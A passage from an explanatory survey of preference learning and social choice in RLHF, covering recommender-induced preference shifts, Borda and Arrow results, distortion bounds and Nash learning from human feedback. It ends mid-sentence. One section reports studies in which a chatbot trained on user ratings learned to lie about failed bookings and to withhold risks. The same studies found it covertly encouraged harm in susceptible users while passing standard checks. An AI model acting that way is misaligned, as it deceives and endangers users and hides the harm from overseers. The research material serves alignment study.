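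One proposed remedy is to train systems to consider only immediate rewards. This removes some incentives to influence people, such as the one in Bob's case, where influence lowers the reward at first but raises it later. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting with one irreversible change, influence that raises the average reward always becomes worthwhile over a long enough period. But a short horizon isn't safe in general either, because it leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate click but makes users trust the recommendations less afterwards.

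### Recommenders that move their users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had already shown this effect in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). A recommender chose what to show simulated users, whose tastes moved toward content they expected to see more of. Some tastes made users more predictable and so easier to engage. The researchers compared a recommender trained for immediate engagement with one trained for engagement over ten steps.

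They also trained a version that had to choose items users would have liked under two other sets of preferences: the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The researchers used the second set to estimate how tastes would change without the recommender's influence.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
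|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the extra requirements | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term training raised engagement by about a third, but users ended up with content that was worthless or worse by their original standards. The extra requirements prevented this but reduced that engagement by about 30%. The simulation shows that the incentive can exist and that training can lead a system to act on it. It doesn't show how strong the incentive is in practice, because the researchers designed the environment to contain it.

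In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction. For example, the share with a positive view of Ukraine's president fell by 7.4 percentage points, and the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 points. Party identification and hostility toward the other party didn't measurably change.

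Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, although about three times as many people were in that part of the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after it was switched off. This may also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects.

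The experiment shows that a feed can cause lasting changes in attitudes. It doesn't show that X's algorithm learned to change attitudes because doing so increased engagement. The changes could be a side effect of the posts it promotes. The asymmetry also means that a developer can't recover people's original preferences by turning a system off for a few weeks, so a fair comparison needs people who haven't yet used it.

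### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and trained it on the ratings after each round of conversations.

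Within a few rounds, the chatbot had learned harmful ways to earn approval. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which raised their later ratings, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks.

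Only some of these cases involve changing what people want. A user who believes a false booking confirmation has been deceived, but still has the same preferences. The undecided smoker is closer to Bob, because the chatbot influences a choice that then affects the rating. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, since it makes harmful choices pleasant.

In a more troubling test, which used conversations resembling therapy, the researchers made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning that they would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This would barely change an average over all users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no clear increase either.

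The researchers tried mixing safety examples into the training and using another language model to filter out harmful conversations. Both helped in some settings, but filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The descriptions of susceptible users made them easy to identify, for instance by implying that they were gullible. Real users may give weaker clues, but a chatbot that remembers months of conversation would have far more information about them.

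### Which self should count?

These experiments have fairly clear victims, but often it isn't obvious which preferences a system should serve. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either override what she wants now or make her original instruction pointless.

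They compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count.

| Whose judgment counts | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier self | Later changes of preference can't directly raise the reward | Ignores legitimate changes of mind |
| The self at each moment | That self is the one living through the moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The final self | Has the most experience to judge from | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
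| The self at each moment, with no planning ahead | Removes the incentive to invest in future influence | Still allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| The self who would exist without the system | Allows natural growth | Gives no credit for changes a tutor or therapist is meant to bring about |
| The self at each moment, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Rules out influence altogether | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
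| A reflective self | Can correct for ignorance and bias | Someone has to decide what counts as good reflection |
| Every possible self | No self is worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

Counting the earlier self's preferences seems safest because the system can't improve its score by changing them, but it can still lead people into lives they hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he would dislike the life if he became one. A system that followed his earlier preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there. And if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collected his preferences, the same rule would keep him one.

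People's later preferences can draw on more experience. Someone who has cooked a recipe knows more about it than they did when they had only read it. But this is a reason to favor the later preference only if it came from better information and not from the system persuading them, and we can't tell which from a rating.

One proposed solution is to appeal to a person's reflective self, meaning what they would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly. In an ambitious version, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. This approach works well for factual mistakes, since almost everyone would rather judge a policy by whether it still exists. It helps less with values. In the kidney study, the participants with stable answers simplified their decisions over time, and a developer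 would have to decide whether that was due to reflection or fatigue before knowing which of their answers to use.

We can't make this decision from the mathematics, because the same numbers can also describe a case in which the influence seems welcome, as Carroll and colleagues point out. Suppose that Bob dislikes piano practice, but a few lessons would make him love it. The rewards could be −100 and then 100, as before, but many people would now want the system to go ahead. The two cases differ in how the change comes about and whether Bob would accept being changed in that way. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that the model can't directly express people's preferences about their own future preferences.

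Their own proposal, in the last row of the table, avoids choosing between selves. It allows a policy π only if every self the person could become expects to do at least as well as if the system did nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged in state θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other allowed policy improves on for some selves without making it worse for others. A chatbot that explains how to remove a wine stain passes easily, because nobody is likely to become a person who wanted the shirt ruined. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. If no useful action is acceptable to every self, Carroll and colleagues suggest, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

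## What does a single reward model do when people disagree?

A chatbot serves many people, who want different things even when each person's preferences are stable. Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's labels and ignores who gave them. If 60% of labellers choose the short answer about wine stains, the Bradley–Terry model treats them like one person who picks it 60% of the time. It therefore treats disagreement as noise, and the rewards it learns are a compromise between the labellers' preferences that none of them chose.

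Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell measured one such compromise in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), using a dataset from Anthropic. Labellers had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, and a reward model trained on all of them couldn't tell the two kinds of label apart. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

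| Labels used for training | Preferred the harmful answer | Predicted choices about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model preferred the harmful answer about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness. A developer might have wanted safety to come first whenever the two goals conflicted, but pooling the labels set the trade-off between them without anyone choosing it.

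### Pooled labels work like votes

The compromise follows an old voting rule. The Borda rule, named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, ranks options by the share of pairwise comparisons they win. The score of an answer y is

Borda(y) = average of P(y over z)

where z is an answer drawn at random and P(y over z) is the share of people's choices that favour y. (If z happens to be y itself, the comparison counts as a half.) Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model gives one answer a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

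Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When training has reached the lowest possible loss, a tiny change in the reward of y makes no difference to the loss. Setting that derivative to zero gives

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y over z)

The right side is the Borda score. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward.

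The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can set each answer's reward separately. It also assumes that both answers in a pair come independently from the same distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues make every answer equally likely, while Halpern and colleagues allow any distribution. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, so the Borda rule describes its general tendency rather than its exact result.

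The distribution of answers matters because it determines which other answers each one is compared with. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. If A and B are equally common, the reward model's ranking of A and B depends on how often C appears.

| Share of answers that are C | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.5% | 49.5% | A |
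| 40% | 57.0% | 63.0% | B |

B overtakes A once C makes up more than 25% of the answers, because B's easy wins over C then outweigh its losses to A. This happens even though nobody has changed their mind. A language model can easily produce this effect by writing the same advice in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a proposed correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone still has to decide which answers count as near-copies.

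It is debatable whether B is a bad choice here. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower support, which can protect minorities from something they strongly dislike. The usual criticism is that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

The rule also rewards people for misreporting their preferences. In the example, the win rates could come from a population in which half the people rank A first, B second and C last. If half of that group claimed to prefer C to B, B's win rate against C would fall from 90% to 65%. With all three answers equally common, this would move A from second place to first.

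Some developers instead take a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A would then come first no matter how common C was. But a majority vote discards the percentages, which are the only sign in the pooled data of how strongly people feel.

### How sharp choices hide strong preferences

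Even with only two answers, the winner can be the one that people value less on average. Suppose 60% of people give A a utility of 0.6 and B a utility of 0.5, while the other 40% give A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 1. The averages are

A: 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.36

B: 0.6 · 0.5 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.70

B is nearly twice as good on average, because the majority only slightly prefers A while the minority strongly prefers B. Which answer gets the higher reward depends on the choice sharpness β.

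| β | Majority choosing A | Minority choosing A | All choices for A | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 12% | 38% | B |
| 20 | 88% | Almost 0% | 53% | A |
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 60% | A |

At β = 2, members of the majority choose almost at random, so their weak preference for A barely affects the total. At β = 20, they choose A reliably even though they gain only 0.1 from it. The minority can't choose B more than 100% of the time, so their choices no longer reflect the size of their loss. The result switches from B to A at a β of about 16.

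Preference training can therefore make people worse off on average. At β = 20, the reward model scores A 0.11 higher. If the policy initially chooses A 50% of the time and λ is 0.1, training raises that probability to 76% and lowers average utility from 0.53 to 0.44.

Collecting more labels of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. If everyone had the same utilities and preferred A by 0.006, A would also win 53% of comparisons at β = 20. The data would be the same, but A would now be the better answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, however many there are. A developer would need more information about each person, such as response times or several answers from the same labeller.

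They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students with low incomes. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This saves most users a little reading, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

Pooling does less harm when disagreement has a simple form. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks answers by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, under mild conditions on that distribution. That assumption might hold for small differences in taste about wording, but it fails for the Pell Grant, where opinions differ far more about one piece of content than about the rest.

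All of this treats average utility as the goal. The usual argument for it comes from a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to RLHF. Suppose that each person's preferences and society's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that society treats everyone alike and is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Then society must rank options by the sum of people's utilities.

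The theorem doesn't explain how to put different people's utilities on one scale, though. The example assumes that a utility of 1 means the same to both groups, and if the minority's true gap were a tenth as large, A would be the better answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that following whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda rule ignores how strongly people feel, which hurts the poorer students but would also limit the influence of a small group of fanatics.

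### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule for combining rankings has some flaw. If there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking and also meet three conditions:

- If everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
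- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda rule breaks the condition about A and B. In the earlier example, A moved ahead of B when some people misreported their view of C, although nobody changed their answer about A and B. By Arrow's theorem, any other voting rule would also break one of the conditions.

The theorem is about rankings, which don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. If developers knew everyone's utilities on a common scale, they could rank answers by average utility and meet all three conditions. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an AI system that serves people who disagree. Developers lack the information to build one this way, but the theorem is no reason to stop looking for it.

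The theorem also allows for every possible set of rankings, and real preferences may be less varied. If people disagree only about how long an answer should be, and each prefers answers closer to their own ideal length, majority voting produces a consistent ranking. A chatbot also doesn't need a collective ranking, because it can give different answers to different people, or give several answers some of the time.

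### When majorities go in circles

Majority voting can fail to produce any ranking at all. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers as follows:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Suppose each person ranks A, B and C consistently, but two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences then form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the 18th century.

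No set of rewards can reproduce these choices. A win rate of two thirds requires a reward gap of log 2, or 0.69, so A would have to be 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A. These gaps add up to 2.08, but for any three rewards, the differences A − B, B − C and C − A must add up to 0. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair.

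Equal scores are a fair summary of people's preferences if the policy can easily produce all three answers, since none has more support than the others. They are less fair if the policy almost never writes C. The choice is then between A and B, and the reward model treats them as equal even though two thirds of people prefer A.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how cycles interact with what a reward model can perceive. A reward model computes the reward from an answer's features, so two answers with the same features get the same reward. The researchers compare the model's loss with the lowest loss possible for a predictor that knows every win rate, and they split the difference exactly:

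excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as identical. The agreement cost comes from win rates that no single reward can fit, such as a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

Suppose that the features can't distinguish A from C in the example above. The reward model must then predict an even split between them, although two thirds of people prefer C. Richer features can distinguish all three answers, but no set of rewards can match the cycle in people's preferences. In both cases the best fit gives every answer the same reward, and the excess loss on each pair is 0.057. This loss is entirely embedding loss in the coarse model and entirely agreement cost in the richer one.

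Dong, Yu and Poupart prove that a lower bound on the embedding loss falls as features become richer, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They found the same pattern in joke ratings and sushi rankings. The total loss was often lowest with a medium number of features.

That conclusion seems too strong. A reward model with richer features can ignore the extra ones and give the same rewards as a coarser model, so with enough data and a full fit, its lowest possible loss can't be higher. The medium-sized optimum probably comes from how the researchers constrained or fitted the rewards. A safer conclusion is that better features can't remove the excess loss caused by people disagreeing, which is the only excess loss left once a fully fitted reward model can tell all the answers apart.

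It is unclear how much cycles matter in practice. Dong, Yu and Poupart cite a 2025 result by Liu, Long and others that large enough problems almost certainly contain a cycle under a probabilistic model of preferences. But a cycle among poor answers does little harm if everyone prefers some other answer to all of them.

### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

Voting theorists judge voting rules by axioms, basic properties that a reasonable rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two of them. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency applies when the majority preferences between pairs of answers form a ranking without cycles. The learned rewards must then follow that ranking if some reward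 function of the permitted kind could produce it.

When a reward model can give every answer any reward, it satisfies Pareto optimality, because the Borda rule does. It doesn't satisfy majority consistency. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the majorities rank A first, B second and C third, but B gets the highest reward once C is common enough.

Real reward models have to generalise, so they can't treat each answer separately. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They assume that people rank answers without error and that every pair appears equally often. They prove that Bradley–Terry training and many other standard losses can then break both axioms.

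A reward model can learn to penalise something that everyone wants. Suppose the two features are detail and kindness.

| Answer | Detail | Kindness | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full | 2 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Exhaustive | 3 | 1 | 1.15 |

A single reward model can penalize a quality that everyone likes. Suppose everyone likes kindness, but people disagree about detail. Seventy percent like detail and rank an exhaustive answer first, a full answer second and a brief answer last, while the other 30% dislike detail and rank the answers in reverse. Every pair then splits 70 to 30, and the best-fitting reward spaces the three answers equally. But going from brief to full adds two points of detail, while going from full to exhaustive adds only one. The first step also adds one more point of kindness than the second, so the reward can make the steps equal only with a weight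 of 0.58 for detail and −0.58 for kindness.

This reward model gives the kinder of two equally detailed answers the lower reward. Labels on pairs that differ only in kindness would help, but Ge and colleagues prove that such a reversal can occur even when the data includes the pair on which everyone agrees. Training optimizes the fit over all comparisons at once, so the model can rank a unanimous pair wrongly if doing so better fits a larger number of contested ones.

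The theorem shows that such datasets exist, but it does not show that they are common. Most reward models learn their features during training instead of keeping them fixed. Learning the features may not avoid the problem, because Halpern and colleagues report that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the failure to richer kinds of reward model.

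The failures come from choosing rewards by minimising a loss over all the comparisons, not from the rewards being linear. Ge and colleagues also construct a voting rule that produces linear rewards and satisfies both axioms, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) does the same with a different method. Developers could therefore avoid the failures, but they would have to use a less familiar training method.

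Dong, Yu and Poupart also cite a 2025 result by Xiao and others that RLHF does respect majorities when only one person labels each pair. Developers usually collect data this way, but the recorded majority on each pair is then a single person's answer.

### How much average utility can disagreement cost?

An axiom is either satisfied or broken, so it can't show whether a failure is serious. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage instead. They define the distortion of a method as

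distortion = worst case of (best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy)

The worst case is over all populations with utilities between 0 and 1. Each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities but the same β, and the number of comparisons is unlimited. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people could get half the utility that was possible.

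They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Without a limit on how far the policy can move, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number.

| β | How often people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one | Distortion no method can rule out | Upper limit for RLHF |
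|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a compact version of the population behind the lower bound, with β = 10 and a long list of answers. One special answer is worth 1 to 4.8% of people and 0 to everyone else. Each of the other answers is worth 0 to that 4.8% and 0.01 to everyone else. The special answer has an average utility of 0.048, about five times that of any other.

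Every comparison in this population splits evenly. The small group almost always chooses the special answer, and this exactly balances the large group's slight tendency to avoid it. The labels therefore contain no information about which answer is special, so any method has to guess, and with a long enough list it will almost always guess wrong.

The number 5 comes from the shape of the logistic curve. At β = 10, a utility gap of 0.01 moves a person's choices about 2.5 percentage points away from an even split. A gap of 1 is 100 times as large but moves them only 50 points, or about 20 times as far, so relative to the smaller gap it counts for about a fifth of what it should.

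For large β, RLHF's worst case without a limit lies between about β and β²/4. NLHF, a method that trains on the comparisons without first turning them into rewards, reaches the lower bound. These differences are small if β is 1 or 2 but large if it is 10. The true β is hard to estimate because people's choices don't reveal it on its own.

### The exponential worst case

RLHF normally limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues show that under this limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. They measure distortion against the best policy within the same KL limit, which makes the comparison fair. They treat DPO as equivalent to RLHF here, so the result also applies to DPO.

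The construction uses three answers, A, B and C. Suppose again that β = 10. Nearly everyone gives C a utility of 1, A a utility of 0.1 and B a utility of 0. Three people in every 10,000 instead give B a utility of 1 and A and C a utility of 0. On average, A has a utility of 0.1 and B has a utility of 0.0003, and people choose A over B 73% of the time.

Now suppose that C appears in the labelled data about 22,000 times as often as A or B. Labellers then almost never compare A with B. They nearly always compare each with C and prefer C, but A wins 0.027% of the time and B wins 0.035%, because a few people love B. The reward model therefore gives B a slightly higher reward than A.

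This would do little harm if the policy could switch to C, which has by far the highest reward. But suppose the reference policy writes A and B about half the time each and C hardly ever. A KL limit of log 2 is just large enough for the policy to move nearly all the probability to either A or B, but too small to make C common if C is rare enough. RLHF moves the probability to B, and people get about 1/330 of the utility they would get from A.

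If the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently, the distortion can grow without limit, even for a fixed β. Gölz and colleagues see this as a risk for public rankings such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two anonymous AI models. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

### A mismatch in the data

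The exponential case depends on labellers comparing answers that the reference policy hardly ever produces. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the compared answers are drawn from the reference policy itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICML 2026) gives an answer. Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards, which means cutting off very high or low rewards before training the policy. They measure the mismatch by an upper limit on the logarithm of how much more common an answer is in one source than in the other. In a representative range of KL penalties, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

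distortion ≈ β · mismatch

In the three-answer example, A makes up half of the reference policy's answers but only about one in 22,000 of the labelled ones. The ratio is about 11,000, and its natural logarithm is 9.3. The logarithm for C is higher. If no answer were more than ten times as common in one source as in the other, the mismatch would be at most 2.3.

When there is no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is at most a constant times β. Every method has a distortion of at least about β/2, so RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible method. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users have diverse preferences.

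This result is a convincing reply to the exponential one, but it leaves the lower bound in place. Brodkey and colleagues point out that the result matches NLHF only in order of growth, not in the exact factor. A constant of 4, for example, would still matter to users. The result also relies on clipping a separate reward model, so it doesn't directly cover DPO, which has none.

How reassuring this is depends on where the comparisons come from. In InstructGPT's basic procedure, labellers compared answers written by the policy, which keeps the mismatch small. Many developers instead use public datasets of answers from other models, as Skywork-Reward-V2 did. These results give a separate reason to label the policy's own answers, which also helped reduce overoptimisation.

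Both papers' results are for worst cases and cover only the average over everyone. Brodkey and colleagues offer some evidence on ordinary disagreement, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one error-free comparison per person, a case in which the theory allows unlimited distortion. They trained a single policy for everyone with NLHF and compared it with the best policy for each of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise.

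The best policy would have given the worst-off group 1.28 times as much utility as the trained policy did, a ratio far below the theoretical worst case. Serving the four coffees at random, however, gave a ratio of only 1.12. Compared with random serving, training raised average utility across the population but made several groups worse off. The experiment didn't test RLHF, and the researchers deliberately included groups with unusual tastes.

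## What can replace a single average?

Standard RLHF turns everyone's choices into one set of rewards and trains one policy on them. Developers could keep the single policy but choose it by a different rule, or they could give different people different answers. Tailoring answers can serve people much better, but it requires some information about who is asking.

### A policy that no rival beats

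*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers to the same question and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. The model doesn't calculate that share from a separate score for each answer, so it can represent majority preferences that form a cycle.

Their method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), then sets up a game between two players. Each player picks a policy, each policy writes an answer, and a player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers that player's answer. NLHF looks for the policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible:

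maximise over π: the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

The two players have the same options, so the highest win rate either can guarantee is 50%. If both use a policy that guarantees 50%, neither can gain by switching. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

In the three-group cycle described earlier, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The table shows how often three policies would win against each answer.

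| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| A half the time, B and C a quarter each | 50% | 54% | 46% |
| A, B and C a third each | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every mix except the equal one loses to some answer. For example, a policy that leans toward A loses to C.

The mix changes gradually as the groups become unequal in size. Suppose 36% of people rank the answers A, B, C, while 32% rank them B, C, A and 32% rank them C, A, B. NLHF then gives A and C 36% of the time each and B 28%. A reward model trained on the same choices would score A highest if all three answers were equally common in the data. Strong optimisation would then produce A every time, although 64% of people prefer C to A. Munos and colleagues point out that in a case like this, a tiny change in group sizes can switch RLHF from always giving one answer to always giving another.

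Voting theorists call the equilibrium a maximal lottery, meaning a set of probabilities over the options that no other set beats on average. Germain Kreweras described it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed the theory in 1984. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove that NLHF produces maximal lotteries when there is no KL penalty. They also cite a 2020 result that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies the main conditions of Arrow's theorem, adapted to random choice.

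If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, five people choose a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last, while three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red wins 7 of its 10 individual comparisons and blue wins 6, so a reward model scores red highest. NLHF picks blue, which three of the five people like best. Removing green would switch the reward model's choice to blue and leave NLHF's unchanged.

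So NLHF follows majorities, and protects minorities only when majorities conflict. With two answers and no KL penalty, it gives the majority's choice every time, even if the majority is 51%. In the earlier example where 60% of people slightly preferred A and 40% strongly preferred B, NLHF would always give A at β = 20, although B was worth nearly twice as much on average.

### What the game guarantees

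NLHF does limit how bad such a loss can be. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility people get, is the lowest any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. Their proof places the logistic curve between two straight lines. If U(π) is the average utility of a policy, this gives

P(π over π′) − 1/2 ≤ β · [U(π)/4 − c · U(π′)], where c = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β

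Now let π be the NLHF policy and π′ the policy with the highest average utility. NLHF wins at least half the time against any rival, so the left side can't be negative. The right side can't be negative either, and therefore

U(π′) / U(π) ≤ 1/(4c)

This bound equals the lower bound given earlier. It holds for any reference policy and any KL limit, as long as the rival stays within the same KL limit.

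It also holds no matter which pairs developers choose to compare. In the earlier worst case for RLHF, the reward model ranked A and B wrongly because labellers rarely compared them. NLHF would use the direct comparison, in which people choose A 73% of the time, so it would move to A.

However, this assumes there is enough data to estimate that 73% accurately. If A and B almost never appear together, the preference model has to estimate their win rate from other pairs, and it could also be wrong. NLHF's advantage is smaller when the compared answers come from the reference policy, because RLHF with clipped rewards comes within a constant factor of the same limit in that case.

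Halpern and colleagues note another weakness of maximal lotteries. Near-copies of an answer can affect the lottery, however small the difference between them, although exact copies don't. This matters because language models produce near-copies all the time.

### Training a language model to play

The equilibrium is easy to compute for three answers, but not for the astronomical number that a language model can write. Training the policy against its latest version can make it cycle, like a rock–paper–scissors player who always picks whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. In many such games, the average of all past policies converges even if the latest policy doesn't, but keeping many copies of a large language model takes a lot of storage.

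Munos and colleagues address this with an algorithm called Nash-MD. At each step, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. The current policy writes one answer, the blend writes another, and the algorithm raises the probability of answers that the preference model expects people to prefer. They add a KL penalty for both players, which ensures that there is exactly one equilibrium, and prove that after T steps

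KL(equilibrium ‖ current policy) ≤ 8 / (λ² · (T + 1))

This bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps with λ = 0.1, and after about 800,000 with λ = 0.01. The proof also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer separately, which isn't true of a neural network.

Later work has looked for faster or more stable methods, though each has conditions of its own:

- Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove fast convergence without a KL penalty, but only if some equilibrium gives every possible answer a positive probability. That seems unlikely for a language model, since most of the text it could write is useless.
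- *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies a possible instability in simple self-play and proposes a version that changes more cautiously.
- Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that standard iterative training can explore too little, with a cost that can grow exponentially in 1/λ. Their remedy deliberately tries out other policies.

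Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries, using the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version won 59.8% of comparisons against an RLHF model. A version trained only against the latest policy was about even with RLHF, winning 48.9%, while one trained only against the fixed reference policy won 14.8%. They caution that this isn't a fair comparison of NLHF and RLHF, because NLHF used a preference model and RLHF used a reward model, and the two models may differ in quality.

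Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested Direct Nash Optimization, a related but more practical method. In each round, the policy writes several answers to a question and a stronger model adds one. An AI annotator rates them all, and the policy trains with DPO on pairs of answers whose ratings differ clearly. After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's win rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

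These large gains are weak evidence for the game-theoretic idea. The annotator gives each answer a single rating, and single ratings can't form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues also acknowledge that the practical version loses the theoretical guarantees. Much of the gain seems to come from the stronger model's answers. In a separate set of runs, leaving them out was one of three changes that each lowered performance by 6 to 10 percentage points. GPT-4o wrote those answers, rated the candidates and judged the final test, so the trained models may partly have learned to write in a way GPT-4o rates highly.

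Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, extend the game to many players, so a policy trains against a population of opponents instead of a single opponent. They report better results than earlier NLHF methods on instruction-following benchmarks, including when the annotators had different preferences.

Even a perfect equilibrium can leave people with answers they dislike. In the equal three-way cycle, each person gets their favourite answer a third of the time and their least favourite just as often. That may be the fairest choice when the system has no information about them, but a system that could identify each person's group could give everyone their favourite every time.

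### Raising the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF keeps one policy for everyone but focuses on the group that does worst. Chakraborty and colleagues introduced it in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) after proving that a single reward can't align a model with sufficiently diverse preferences. The method uses a separate reward model for each group and then trains the policy to

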